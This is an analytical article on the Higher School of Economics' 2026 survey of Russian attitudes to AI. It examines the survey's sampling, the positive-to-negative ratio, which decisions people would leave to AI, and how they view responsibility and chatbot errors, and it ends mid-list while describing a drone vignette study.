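# The 2026 Higher School of Economics survey of Russian attitudes to AI

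## The report and the survey behind it

*Perception of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the Population of Russia* is an analytical report that the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a state university in Moscow, published in November 2026. It reports that 41% of Russians see the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) as positive, 11% see it as negative, and 40% see it as equally positive and negative. The figures come from Research on AI in Russian Regions (RoAIRR 2026), an online survey of 6,452 adults that an HSE research center commissioned in summer 2026.

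HSE announced the results on 20 November. The main press account is *Использовавшие ИИ считают его благом* ("Those who have used AI consider it a good thing", 2026) from the Russian technology news site CNews, which attributes its information to HSE representatives. The business daily Vedomosti ran a press release the same day, titled *В НИУ ВШЭ оценили отношение россиян к искусственному интеллекту* (2026). Early coverage therefore relies largely on results that the university selected.

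### Authors and contents

A team wrote the report under the general editorship of Anton Kazun, who directs HSE's Institute for Industrial and Market Studies and its International Center for the Study of Institutions and Development. HSE University's staff page, *Anton Kazun*, describes him as a sociologist by training who has been at the university since 2011 and teaches in its Department of Applied Economics. His earlier conference papers dealt mostly with Russian lawyers, law enforcement and pressure on business in the regions. This background may explain why the report looks at when people delegate decisions, and why it links trust in AI to a person's past experience of delegating them to other people or to technology.

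Besides AI's overall effect, the survey covered the fields in which respondents would accept decisions by AI. On 4 December HSE released further results from the same report, on responsibility and error. CNews' *Верят ИИ, но ответственность с себя не снимают* (2026), which carried that release, reports that 58% of Russians accept responsibility for the consequences of using AI, while awareness that AI systems can give confident but false answers is fairly low. The order of questions matters in any survey, because a person who has just answered several questions about chatbots' mistakes may judge AI more harshly than one who meets the general question first. Neither CNews article gives RoAIRR's question order.

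### Fieldwork

The International Center for the Study of Institutions and Development paid for the survey and wrote its technical specification, the contractor's instructions on whom to question and how. OMI, very probably the research company Online Market Intelligence, collected the answers between 4 and 27 August 2026 from people aged 18 and over. Online Market Intelligence also works for technology firms. CNews' *Исследование «Яндекса» и OMI* (2026), for example, reports a survey on forgetfulness that OMI carried out with Yandex, the owner of Russia's leading search engine.

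A sample of 6,452 is large for a Russian opinion poll. The Russian pollster Public Opinion Foundation (FOM) questioned 1,500 adults in 104 localities and 53 regions about AI in April 2023, according to Interfax (2023). A larger sample reduces the error that comes from chance. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 41%, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points for 6,452 people and about 2.5 points for 1,500. The formula assumes a random sample of the whole population, which online surveys seldom have, so the 1.2 points are best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

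The survey's name suggests that its designers wanted to compare regions, but the sample is less adequate for that purpose. If OMI spread the interviews evenly over Russia's more than 80 regions, each region would have fewer than 80 respondents and a margin of error of about 11 points. The Center may have chosen fewer regions to avoid this, but CNews does not list them. It also does not mention quotas (target numbers for respondents of a given sex, age or type of settlement) or weighting (counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population).

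### The question and the mixed answer

CNews' account also omits the exact wording of the main question and the list of answers that respondents could choose from. The article refers variously to the "influence" of AI, to AI as a positive or negative "phenomenon", and to people's attitude to the "development" of AI. A respondent's answer could reasonably depend on which wording was used, since someone may find today's tools useful and still dislike the direction in which the technology is developing.

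It is also unclear whose benefit the respondents had in mind. Other Russian pollsters have specified this in their questions, but in different ways. In July 2026, VTsIOM, the state-owned Russian Public Opinion Research Center, asked internet users whether AI would bring them personally more benefit or more harm over the next three to five years (Karpenko, 2026, *Большая часть населения России поддерживает развитие ИИ*). FOM asked in 2023 about the good of mankind. The HSE figure could refer to personal benefit, the good of mankind or the benefit to Russian society, and comparisons with other polls have to allow for that.

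Almost as many people chose the mixed answer, that AI is equally positive and negative, as chose the favorable one. The mixed group probably includes people with little in common. A teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot but also has to mark essays written by one has good reason to choose this answer. Someone who has never thought about AI might also choose it because the middle option feels comfortable. The 40% figure for the mixed answer doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of respondent.

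More respondents choose a middle position when they see it among the options than when they have to volunteer it. Web forms normally show every option, while a telephone interviewer can read out "positive" and "negative" and record "both" only if the respondent insists. In FOM's 2023 poll, 14% thought the spread of AI could be both beneficial and harmful, and another 24% were undecided. TASS's *Russians more optimistic about artificial intelligence than Americans, poll shows* reports a June 2026 VTsIOM study in which 47% of Russians said the development of AI made them both anxious and excited. Opinion may well have changed between those dates, but the questions also differ, and a visible middle option could account for part of the gap between 14% and the later figures.

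The three HSE shares add up to 92%. The other 8% presumably found it hard to say, an answer that Russian pollsters commonly allow.

### What respondents had in mind

In everyday speech, Russians often call AI tools "neural networks" (*neiroseti*), mostly meaning chatbots and image generators. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, was the most widely used in VTsIOM's December 2025 survey of internet users, with 38%, followed by GigaChat with 21%, DeepSeek with 20% and Alisa AI with 18%, according to TASS. GigaChat belongs to Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which is majority state-owned. DeepSeek is Chinese. Alisa AI is Yandex's successor to a voice assistant that many Russians already knew from their phones and smart speakers.

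People use these products for fairly ordinary things. ComNews' *Около 80% опрошенных используют Поиск и ИИ-ассистентов для получения конкретных ответов* (2026) describes an OMI study in which about 80% of participants used search engines and AI assistants to get specific answers. For basic information tasks, the shares using the two kinds of tool differed by only two or three percentage points. VTsIOM's *Нейросети в нашей жизни* found that Russians use some of the tools more for household and factual questions and others more for professional, complex or creative work. A respondent asked about "AI" in August 2026 was therefore likely to think first of an assistant on a phone or computer. Facial recognition, credit scoring and military systems are also AI, and a questionnaire that began by describing them might have drawn different answers.

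### Online panels, telephone polls and home interviews

Companies that run online surveys usually take their respondents from an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for a small reward. The company invites members until it has filled its quotas. This is quick and makes a sample of several thousand affordable, but the members chose themselves. In Russia, an online panel leaves out people who do not use the internet, who are mostly old and more often live in villages. It also tends to have too few people who go online only to call relatives or watch films. The people it does reach are generally at ease with technology. Kuzina and Shcherbakov of HSE, using data from the state statistics service Rosstat, found that 93% of recent internet users rated the effect of digital technology on their lives as positive, and fewer than 1% as negative.

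Panel members may also differ from other internet users. In the OMI study on search and assistants, 96% of participants used both kinds of tool, 59% constantly and 37% from time to time. VTsIOM's July 2026 figure for internet users who had ever tried a neural network was 78%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since OMI may have deliberately recruited people who already used such tools. RoAIRR did include people who do not use AI, because HSE reports their answers separately.

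In a telephone poll, a computer typically generates random numbers, most of them mobile. Nearly every adult in Russia has a phone, so the method can reach a pensioner in a village without internet access. Most calls fail, however. Telephone fraud is common in Russia, and many people ignore unknown numbers or hang up on strangers who ask questions. The people who do take part tend to be less wary and less busy, and the pollster has little information about everyone else.

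A face-to-face probability sample comes closest to the textbook method. The organizers draw localities at random, then addresses within them, then one person in each household, so that every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Only samples of this general kind give margins of error a firm basis. Interviewers still miss some residents of city apartment blocks with locked entrances and some young adults who are rarely at home, and organizers often exclude remote northern settlements because of the cost. HSE has long experience with home interviews through the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey (RLMS-HSE), which has followed Russian households since the 1990s and is separate from RoAIRR.

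Weighting can correct some of these gaps. If, to use invented numbers, people over 60 make up 28% of adults but only 14% of a sample, the pollster counts each of them as two people and each younger respondent as about 0.84, so that the sample's age mix matches the population's. But the older people in an online sample all use the internet, so counting them twice adds no information about those who don't.

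The absence of offline Russians is unlikely on its own to overturn the HSE finding. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that 10% of Russian adults are offline and the survey missed all of them. If they viewed AI negatively as often as RoAIRR's non-users did (16%), the national share of negative answers would rise from 11% to 11.5%. If all of them were negative, which is implausible, it would reach about 20%. An excess of AI users among the people who were online and willing to answer is harder to rule out. AI users are the most favorable group in the survey, and weighting by age, sex and region would leave much of that excess in place.

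## What the four-to-one ratio measures

The four-to-one ratio is the share of respondents who called AI's effect positive divided by the share who called it negative. Dividing 41 by 11 gives 3.7, which CNews rounded up when it wrote that almost four times as many Russians consider AI a good thing as consider it harmful. The ratio leaves out 48% of the sample, made up of the 40% who gave the mixed answer and the 8% who gave none of the three answers.

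### Other ways to state the result

Pollsters often subtract the negative share from the positive share instead of dividing, which here gives a balance of plus 30 percentage points. They can also exclude respondents who took no side, in which case 79% of the rest were positive. Both figures make opinion look comfortably favorable, but 59% of all respondents did not call AI positive. A newspaper could have accurately reported that most Russians do not see AI as a good thing, or that nine in ten do not see it as a bad one.

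The ratio does not measure how many people hold an opinion. In a country where 75% were positive and 20% negative, it would be 3.75, about the same as in the HSE survey. It would also be 3.75 in a country where 7.5% were positive, 2% were negative and nearly everyone else was undecided. The balance, which is the positive share minus the negative share, would be 55 points in the first country and 5.5 in the second.

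Because the negative share is small, slight changes in it move the ratio a good deal. With 9% negative instead of 11%, the ratio would be 4.6, and with 13% it would be 3.2. A two-point change in the positive share would move it only to 3.5 or 3.9. Comparisons of such ratios between polls are therefore sensitive to how each negative share was measured.

The ratio also depends on how the mixed answers are treated. If the questionnaire had forced the mixed group to choose a side and they had split evenly, the result would have been 61% positive and 31% negative. The ratio would have been 2.0, although the balance would still have been 30 points. If they had divided in the same proportion as everyone who took a side, the ratio would have stayed at 3.7. A tie would have required 35 of the 40 points to go to the negative side, which is hard to imagine among people who had just called AI positive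 and negative in equal measure. Positive answers would very likely still lead under a forced choice, but the ratio might no longer be close to four to one.

The remaining 8% is about 516 people. Because the published shares are rounded to whole numbers, the true remainder could be anywhere from 6.5% to 9.5%. These people may not all have been undecided. Some questionnaires offer "no effect" as an answer, and a person who thinks AI changes little has an opinion. If HSE had excluded this group, the shares would have been about 45% positive, 12% negative and 43% mixed, with the same ratio of positive to negative.

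### Sampling error

For a random sample, the uncertainty in the ratio depends on the number of people in each group. In this survey, about 2,645 respondents were positive and 710 negative, a ratio of 3.73. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of a ratio, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. The standard error of the logarithm is √(1/2,645 + 1/710), or about 0.042. Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of 1.086. Dividing and multiplying 3.73 by that factor gives a 95% interval from 3.43 to 4.05.

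The 710 negative answers account for about four fifths of the variance in the ratio. The balance of positive over negative answers has a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points either way. Rounding adds nearly as much uncertainty to the ratio as chance does, since true shares of 40.5% positive and 11.5% negative would give a ratio of 3.5, and 41.5% and 10.5% would give 4.0.

This interval assumes that OMI drew its 6,452 respondents at random from the whole adult population. They came from an online panel whose members signed themselves up, so such a narrow range isn't justified. Any weighting would widen the interval somewhat. If it doubled the variance, for example, the range would become 3.3 to 4.2. The wider interval would still account only for chance, and not for any bias from self-selection.

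Selection bias is the larger problem. The ratio in a sample equals the true ratio multiplied by how many times likelier favorable people are to take part than unfavorable people. If people who like AI were one and a half times as likely to take part as people who dislike it, a true ratio of 2.5 would appear as 3.75. Surveying 60,000 people in the same way would narrow the confidence interval but leave this bias in place.

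Offline Russians are too few to account for much of this. HSE's Institute for Statistical Studies and Economics of Knowledge, using Rosstat data, put the share of Russian households with an internet connection at 92% in 2025. Still, a factor of one and a half seems plausible for an internet survey about technology. To produce the HSE result from an evenly divided population, the factor would have to be 3.7, which would be extreme. The survey is therefore better evidence that favorable Russians outnumber unfavorable ones than that the ratio is four to one.

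### Results by use, age and education

AI users were the most favorable group, with 57% positive, as were 53% of respondents aged 18 to 29. For the warier groups, CNews reports the negative share instead: 16% of non-users, 12% of people aged 60 and over, and 12% of people without higher education.

The figures for people over 60 and people without a degree are only one point above the 11% for the whole sample. If people over 60 made up 15% of respondents, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The difference for people without a degree, who are probably a much larger group, may be real but is still small. Older and less educated Russians on an online panel are barely more hostile to AI than the sample as a whole.

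Age makes more difference to positive attitudes. Among respondents under 30, 53% were positive. If that group made up 15% of the sample, about 39% of older respondents were positive, a gap of 14 points. The gap between AI users and non-users is probably about twice as large, depending on how many respondents use AI.

### How many respondents are users

If HSE counted every respondent as either a user or a non-user, its percentages imply that users made up between 31% and 72% of the sample. If the share were higher, users' positive answers alone would exceed the 41% total for positive answers. If it were lower, non-users' negative answers alone would exceed the 11% total for negative answers. Allowing for rounding widens the range to about 26% to 73%.

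HSE therefore probably did not count people as "users" just for having tried AI once. In July, VTsIOM found that 78% of internet users had done so, which is above the upper limit. HSE may have required more regular use, or it may have had a third category for people who tried AI and gave it up, in which case the limits no longer hold.

Estimates of AI use in Russia vary widely with the definition:

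- The research company Magram MR estimated that 50% of Russians use AI regularly, as CNews reported in November 2026.
- Half of the respondents in a poll by Kontur, a business software company, had used neural networks for work, according to CNews.
- The financial marketplace Vyberu.ru found that 24% used them every day, according to CNews' *24% опрошенных россиян используют нейросети ежедневно* (2026).
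- The analytics service of the mobile operator Beeline put users at one Russian in nine in the first quarter of 2026, according to www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026).

Beeline's estimate is so much lower partly because it comes from aggregated, anonymized data rather than a survey, and an operator's data can miss a good deal of chatbot use. Someone who opens a chatbot over home Wi-Fi leaves no trace on the mobile network. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so many people reach it through a virtual private network, which hides the destination from the operator. This may be why Beeline gave ChatGPT a share of only 7%, against 67% for Alisa AI, although ChatGPT had led VTsIOM's survey a few months earlier. Beeline's figure of one in nine is probably too low for the country as a whole, but unlike all the higher figures, it does not depend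 on who is willing to answer surveys.

Magram MR's 50% is the most convenient assumption for the HSE sample, since it refers to regular use and falls near the middle of the possible range. If half the respondents are users, the missing shares can be calculated from the totals. Users would account for 28.5 points of the 41% positive, and the remaining 12.5 points would mean that 25% of non-users are positive. Non-users would account for 8 points of the 11% negative, and the remaining 3 points would mean that 6% of users are negative.

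On these figures, positive views outnumber negative ones by 9.5 to 1 among users and by only 1.6 to 1 among non-users. Non-users would lean toward approval as long as users made up less than about 61% of the sample. Among users, 37% took no side, compared with 59% of non-users. That would suggest that a good part of the mixed answer comes from people with little experience of AI, and not mainly from regular users who have weighed its benefits against its faults.

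### How the ratio changes with the share of users

The table applies these estimated shares to populations with different proportions of users, holding opinion within each group constant.

| Users in the population | Positive | Negative | Balance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (one in nine) | 29% | 15% | +14 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 35% | 13% | +22 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 41% | 11% | +30 | 3.7 |
| 70% | 47% | 9% | +38 | 5.3 |

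If 30% of Russian adults used AI by HSE's definition, but half of the panel did, the national ratio would be about 2.7 to one. The excess of users in the sample would be enough to explain the difference from four to one, even if everyone answered honestly and OMI made no mistakes in the fieldwork.

The result depends on the assumption that users made up half the sample. If they made up 40%, the same method would put the share of non-users with a positive view higher, at 30%, and the ratio for a country with 30% users would be 3.1. If they made up 60%, that ratio would be 2.1. The calculation also assumes that users who belong to online panels think like users who do not. Panel members may be more enthusiastic about AI, in which case even the corrected ratio would be too high.

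Differences in use could also explain the results by age. If 57% of users and 25% of non-users were positive at every age, about 88% of young respondents would have to be users to produce their 53% positive result, which is plausible for people under 30 who answer surveys online. The 12% negative among people over 60 would require about 40% of them to be users. That looks high, so older panel members may dislike AI less than would be expected from how many of them use it. HSE could check this by publishing the answers of users and non-users within each age group.

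### What Russians use AI for

Among people who use AI for work or study, 54% use it for between 1% and 25% of their tasks, CNews reported on 26 November, citing the same HSE report. The most popular use is finding and explaining information, and HSE concludes that people still do most of their work themselves. In the Kontur poll, people also most often looked to AI for information and ideas.

A survey by the Russian research center NAFI seems to contradict this. CNews' *62% россиян, использующих ИИ в работе, применяют его практически во всех рабочих* (2026) reports that 62% of Russians who use AI at work apply it to practically all their work tasks. NAFI's figure covers only work, while HSE's also includes study. HSE's question also seems closer to measuring how much people depend on AI, and NAFI's how widely they have tried it. For example, an accountant who occasionally asks a chatbot about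 invoices, tax rules and letters to clients might say both that AI helps with every kind of task and that it plays a part in only one task in ten.

In a further release from the HSE report, which CNews carried on 24 November, 19% of Russians said they turn to AI for emotional support. Among those aged 18 to 29, 40% had done so sometimes or regularly. If that age group made up 15% of respondents, the average among older people would be about 15%, so the habit is not confined to the young. It may affect how people answer the general question about AI, because someone who confides in a chatbot is judging something more intimate than a search tool, and could easily be both grateful for it and uneasy about it.

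The 57% approval among users is good evidence that they are satisfied with AI for looking things up, where a wrong answer usually does little harm. It is weaker evidence about uses they have not tried, or in which a mistake would do serious harm.

### Why users are more favorable

Using AI may make people think better of it, for example by saving them time. In Magram MR's survey, 65% of users said that neural networks help them work faster. But approval may also lead to use, since people who expect AI to be helpful are more likely to install an assistant. And people who find the tool disappointing stop using it and may then count as non-users, which leaves a more satisfied group of users even if trying AI changes no one's opinion.

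Other traits could produce the same gap even if neither cause were at work. A young office worker in Moscow probably has more opportunities to use AI than a retired driver in a small town, and may also be more optimistic about technology in general. HSE questioned respondents only once, so simply comparing AI users with non-users cannot separate these explanations.

Interviewing the same people twice would help show whether approval of AI leads to use, use leads to approval, or both. Some people who did not use AI at the first interview would probably have started by the second. If approval leads to use, these new users should already have been more favorable at the first interview than those who remained non-users. If use leads to approval, their opinion should improve after they start, and by more than that of the continuing non-users. In an invented example, 25% of continuing non-users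 are positive both times, while the share among new users rises from 45% to 57%. Of the final 32-point gap, 20 points existed before the new users started and 12 appeared afterwards.

The research company ROMIR and HSE's School of Communications run a study with roughly this design, an annual survey of Russian attitudes to information technology. ROMIR's *Practice vs. Panic* reports that the second round followed 81.2% of the earlier respondents. According to the report on the first round, from 2024, the organizers wanted a tool for long-term monitoring and combined an online questionnaire with an analysis of a million messages from social media and online news. If both questionnaires asked about AI use, the individual answers would allow the comparison described above.

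Repeated polls of different people are much less useful for this purpose. VTsIOM found that the share of internet users who had used neural networks rose from 73% to 78%. Even if approval among the new users rose by the full 32 points, this five-point rise in use would lift the overall positive share by only 1.6 points, which is less than the margin of error in a poll of 1,500 people.

An experiment would give the clearest answer. Researchers could offer a random half of a group of non-users a free subscription and some training, then ask everyone the same question several months later. They would have to compare everyone who received the offer, including those who never opened the program, with everyone who did not. Otherwise the group of users would again be self-selected enthusiasts.

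Whether using AI makes people approve of it or approval leads them to use it matters little for correcting the 2026 ratio, because an excess of users distorts the sample either way, but it matters a good deal for predicting later ratios. If use increases approval, a rise in users from 50% to 70% of the population could raise the ratio from 3.7 toward 5.3. If approval mainly leads to use, the same rise would bring less enthusiastic people into the user group. The share of users who are positive would fall below 57%, and the national ratio would stay close to where it was.

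## Which decisions Russians would leave to AI

More Russians approve of AI in certain fields than call its overall effect positive. In the HSE report RoAIRR 2026, 61% of respondents approved of introducing AI and making decisions with it in education, and 55% approved in social support. These were the highest approval rates for any field, according to CNews.

### Approval by field

At least 20% of the sample approved of AI in education without having a positive view of AI as a whole, since 61% approved of it there and only 41% were positive overall. That is about a third of everyone outside the positive group. Most of these people probably gave the mixed answer, since someone who thinks AI is harmful is unlikely to want it in schools. Some of the mixed group therefore seem to object to particular uses of AI more than to the technology itself. Education was the most accepted field, but 39%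 still did not approve of AI there.

The 61% covers both introducing AI and letting it shape decisions, and people may feel differently about the two. A parent might welcome a program that picks exercises to suit a child's level but object to one that decides whether the child moves up a year. HSE found that people tend to support AI in education as an aid that makes teaching more personal, so the 61% probably reflects support for the first kind of program more than the second.

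The result for social support is more surprising, because a wrongly refused claim can leave a family without money for months. Respondents may have reasoned that the rules for benefits are written down, and that a program would apply them more evenly than an overworked official. They may also have pictured something more modest, such as a chatbot that explains which documents to bring, where a mistake would mean a wasted trip.

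Survey respondents can also approve of AI without having to pay for it. According to a November 2026 CNews article on Magram MR's research, Russians are not ready to pay for AI-based educational products. A parent can, without contradiction, want the school to use AI at public expense and prefer to pay a human tutor, but the 61% does not measure demand.

Acceptance is lower in the arts. In November 2026, CNews reported that more than half of Russians oppose the use of AI in art, citing a joint survey by the music service KION Music and the technology media project Hi-Tech Mail. Acceptance is higher for housework. *A Quarter of Russians Fear Losing Their Jobs Due to AI* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that almost 70% of respondents to a survey for the state-owned bank VTB would accept a human-like robot with AI at home for cleaning and cooking. The survey, conducted in February 2026, covered 1,500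 adults, only in settlements of more than 100,000 people.

The samples differ too much to rank housework, education and art exactly, but the gap between housework and art is wide. Fear of mistakes can't fully explain it. People may accept a robot cleaner because a badly cleaned floor is easy to notice and fix, but a bad song does even less harm. People who oppose AI in art are more likely to be thinking of musicians' incomes, or to value a song partly because a person wrote it.

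### Skill and the habit of delegating

HSE describes the field of use as an important factor in whether people trust AI. It also found that people's willingness to delegate particular tasks to AI depends on their skill with AI technologies and on whether they have previously delegated decisions to other people or to technology.

People delegate a decision when they let someone or something else make a choice they could make themselves, as when a driver follows a navigation app's route without checking the map or a saver lets an adviser choose investments. The link HSE found between delegating to AI and having relied on people, such as advisers or accountants, is the more informative part of its finding, because familiarity with technology alone would not explain it. The link suggests that some people hand over decisions more readily than others, whoever or whatever makes them.

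The link with skill has several possible explanations. Skilled users may have learned which tasks AI does well, which should make them more willing to delegate some tasks and less willing to delegate others. Or people who like to delegate may have had more reason to learn the tools. HSE could distinguish between these explanations by comparing skilled and unskilled respondents in each field. If the first is right, the skilled group's approval should vary more between fields.

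In October 2026 HSE's Institute for Statistical Studies and Economics of Knowledge published another study, this one of people who use AI services. It assessed their skills, how much they trust these services and which functions they would hand over to AI, CNews reported. The data came from an online survey of internet users, part of the institute's regular monitoring of digital transformation. People who have never tried AI naturally have few skills with it, so a sample that includes them makes it hard to tell whether willingness to delegate is linked to skill or just to having used AI. A study of users alone avoids this problem, but its respondents should be more willing to delegate than Russians in general.

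AI users are probably overrepresented in RoAIRR's online panel. If skilled people are more willing to delegate to AI, approval in the whole population is likely to be lower than the panel's 61% for education and 55% for social support. Suppose users make up half the panel but only 30% of adults, and approval in each field is 20 points higher among users than non-users. National approval would then be 4 points lower than in the panel, at 57% for education and a bare majority of 51% for social support.

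### Advice and final decisions

Support for AI drops steeply when pollsters distinguish giving advice from making the decision. In a joint poll by Sberbank and the media holding Rambler&Co, which CNews published in November 2026, 80% of respondents thought that in important matters such as medicine or finance, AI should help people but not decide for them. Another 13% would give simple tasks to neural networks and leave complex ones to people. Only 2% would let neural networks decide independently, provided someone had verified their reliability.

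The wording favored the cautious answer, because mistakes in medicine and finance can do serious harm and the most popular option let respondents keep AI's help without giving up anything. A poll about choosing a film or planning a route would surely have produced more than 2%. Media companies also often recruit respondents from their own websites' readers, and if Rambler&Co did so here, the 80% describes those readers better than it describes the country. But a different sample would be unlikely to reverse a margin of 80 to 2.

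Sberbank sells AI products, including GigaChat, and had no obvious interest in finding that customers don't want AI to make decisions, although the finding suits a company that presents its products as assistants. Sber's own long-term monitoring, which the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported in July 2026, found that more than 80% of Russians consider AI useful. The two findings are compatible, since people can consider AI useful without wanting it to make the final decision.

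In the same poll, some 43% of respondents expected neural networks to make life harder over the next five years. More than a quarter thought AI would make certain everyday tasks more convenient, and a further 13% hoped for more noticeable improvements. When asked what would increase their trust in neural networks, 37% chose being able to turn to a human specialist at any time, the most popular answer. This is consistent with the wish for AI to remain an adviser, because a specialist can explain a decision or overturn it.

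VTsIOM asked about AI more broadly in July 2026. In its review *Этика искусственного интеллекта* ("The ethics of artificial intelligence"), 67% of Russians said that AI should be used only in some areas of life, 19% supported using it everywhere and 9% opposed using it at all. These shares had hardly changed since 2023. Men (24%) and millennials (27–29%) were more likely than average to support using AI everywhere.

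Comparing VTsIOM's 19% with HSE's 41% suggests that at least half of the people who view AI positively would still keep it out of some areas. The comparison is rough because the two polls had different samples, but it fits HSE's finding that approval depends on the field. The 9% who reject AI altogether are also close to the 11% in the HSE survey who consider its effect negative, although the two groups may include different kinds of people.

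VTsIOM's respondents were particularly doubtful that AI can make ethical decisions. Only 6% believed AI can currently make decisions that follow ethical and moral norms, and 33% believed it never will. Oleg Mavrin, an expert at VTsIOM, told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that eight in ten do not believe algorithms can act according to ethical norms. If the 33% are among those eight in ten, nearly half of Russians think AI cannot make ethical decisions now but do not rule out that it could later.

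Mavrin's explanation was that neural networks almost always outperform people in narrow tasks with clear rules, but have no inner criterion of truth and cannot bear responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. Respondents may have had simpler reasons. Some probably think a machine has no conscience, whatever it decides, and better software alone would do little to persuade them. Others may think it could follow moral rules but that its owners would choose the wrong ones. They might change their minds if they trusted the owners.

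VTsIOM also found that 77% want labels on products, images and decisions created with AI. Labels would let people act on their preferences about where AI is used. For example, an applicant who accepts AI's help with a form but doesn't want it to decide the claim can object only if told whether a person or AI made the decision.

Russians already preferred human decisions more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In August 2021, HSE's Centre for Studies of Civil Society and the Nonprofit Sector asked 2,007 adults in 43 regions whether a person or an AI system should make the final decision on civil issues in the future. The examples in the question were public service and tax websites and the automatic grading of students. Eighty-five percent chose a person. Young people and those with high incomes were more likely than others to prefer technology.

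The examples from 2021 come largely from schools and public services, the two fields where RoAIRR's respondents accepted AI most readily in 2026. But the surveys asked different questions, so their results don't show that Russians have changed their minds. In 2021 respondents had to choose who should have the final say, while in 2026 they could approve of AI and assume that a teacher or an official would check its work. A person who wants AI to suggest a mark and a teacher to confirm it would be in the 85% in 2021 and the 61% in 2026.

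The share of respondents who did not choose a person fell from 15% in 2021 to 2% in the Sber poll, but this does not mean that trust in AI has collapsed. The 15% may include undecided respondents, and the earlier question had no middle option, whereas Sber's respondents could give AI the simple tasks. In line with these results, a study by the social network Odnoklassniki and the science site Nauka Mail, which Lenta.ru reported on 5 November 2026, found that Russians see AI mainly as an assistant under human control.

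Human control can vary widely in practice. A benefits official with time to read each file may use a program's recommendation as a second opinion, while one who has to process a hundred recommendations a day may approve nearly all of them unread. A person makes the final decision in both cases, but only the first official gives applicants the protection that the 80% or the 85% presumably wanted. To measure what people would accept, pollsters would have to describe how much checking takes place, and perhaps how much longer applicants would wait for it.

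### Responsibility for the consequences

CNews reports that 58% of respondents to the HSE survey accepted responsibility for the consequences of using AI, including 70% of those with higher education and 49% of those with general secondary schooling or less. The share was also above average among respondents aged 18 to 29 (64%) and those over 60 (65%).

If these two age groups each made up 15% of the sample, about 55% of people between 30 and 59 accepted responsibility. This share may be lower because people in the middle group are more likely to use AI in a job, where an employer may have chosen the program and a manager may sign off the result. Students and pensioners have usually decided on their own to ask a chatbot a question. This explanation is a guess, which HSE could check by separating private use from use at work.

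Answers differ much more by education than by age. Graduates more often have jobs in which they sign documents and are responsible for other people's work, which may shape how they think about a tool. They may also be quicker to recognize which answer sounds responsible. Respondents risk nothing by saying "I am responsible" in a questionnaire, so a better test would be what people do when a chatbot's advice has cost them money.

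These figures also allow a rough upper limit on the share of graduates in the sample. If people with vocational training, the middle group by education, accepted responsibility at least as often as the least educated group, graduates made up at most (58 − 49)/(70 − 49), or 43%, of respondents after any weighting. Allowing for rounding raises the limit to about 48%. Graduates therefore probably did not dominate this online panel, although such panels often contain too many of them.

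It is unclear whether respondents accepted responsibility themselves or assigned it to humans in general. CNews writes that 58% take responsibility upon themselves, but describes the 70% as agreeing that responsibility remains with the human. A patient could believe that a human must answer for a wrong diagnosis and mean the doctor, the hospital or the company that made the program. If the questionnaire referred to people in general, the 58% would reflect a belief that machines can't be responsible, and would be weak evidence that respondents would take the blame themselves.

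Responsibility also depends on who chose to use AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine and follows its advice has chosen to use it, but a family whose benefit claim is wrongly rejected by a program had no such choice, and few people would hold the family responsible for the mistake. The 58% figure therefore makes most sense for assistants that people choose to use. It is much less informative about social support, where an institution would make that choice for them.

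### Awareness of confident errors

HSE found that Russians know relatively little about what it calls AI's "confident errors". A chatbot composes its answer by predicting which words are likely to come next, and the result can be fluent but false. It may invent a court ruling, with a date and a case number, and describe it in the same tone as a real one. Researchers usually call such errors hallucinations.

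The headline of CNews' article describes Russians' attitude as contradictory because they trust AI but still hold themselves responsible. These do not necessarily conflict, since most drivers trust their brakes and also accept that they must answer for an accident. Whether people can accept a risk they don't know about is a harder question.

In one sense, people can take responsibility for what an AI does without understanding language models. They can promise to answer for the outcome whatever its cause, as a guarantor can sign for a friend's loan without knowing the friend's other debts. Respondents who meant this kind of responsibility were saying that they would not blame the machine.

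Accepting a risk in the sense of consenting to it requires knowing about it. A patient who agrees to an operation without hearing about a serious side effect has not accepted it, even after signing a form that covers "all consequences". By the same standard, a person who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in a reliable database has not consented to the chance that it will make one up. If the company knew of the danger and did not explain it clearly, it would bear part of the blame.

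Knowing that computers make mistakes may not be enough to make people check the right answers. People usually decide what to check by looking for signs of doubt, such as hesitation, vagueness or poor grammar, and a confidently worded error has none of them. Users who don't know about such errors may therefore check the wrong answers, or check nothing, and still sincerely say that they accept the consequences.

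The size of the overlap depends on how many respondents knew of such errors. If, for example, 40% did, then at least 18% of the whole sample accepted responsibility without knowing of them, which is nearly a third of those who accepted it. The share could be much higher, because some of the 40% will have refused responsibility. HSE has both answers for each respondent and could publish the exact figure. A breakdown by education would be especially useful. If graduates are also the best informed, most of the 70% who accepted responsibility would have known of the errors, while few of the 49% who did so in the least educated group might have known.

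Commenting on VTB's February survey, Vadim Kulik, deputy chairman of the bank's management board, said that people start using services first and only then try to understand how they work, www1.ru reported. If so, many Russians will learn that AI makes confident errors by encountering one. Some will become more careful, and others may stop using AI. Some of the current approval of AI could therefore fade, particularly among new users, but HSE's single round of interviews cannot show how much.

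Self-reported awareness can also mislead, since people may say they know of hallucinations when they have only heard the word. A test that asked respondents to find the false statement in a chatbot's answer would be more convincing. Researchers have begun to measure knowledge of AI. *Measurement of AI Literacy of Russian Adults* (Davydov and Fedorov, 2026) presents methods and results for the adult population. Fedorov heads VTsIOM, so such a measure could one day appear in the same poll as questions about trust and responsibility.

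### An experiment with drones

Surveys such as RoAIRR cover responsibility in the abstract. In a vignette experiment, people judge short descriptions of specific situations, and researchers randomly vary the details to see which ones change the judgments. Zernova, an independent researcher, and Rodionova, of HSE, used this method in *Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones* (2025) to study how Russians judge the actors in a conflict between two states.

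They varied three details:

- The mission had eight versions. Seven were military, ranging from a fire attack to peacekeeping, and one was non-military for comparison.
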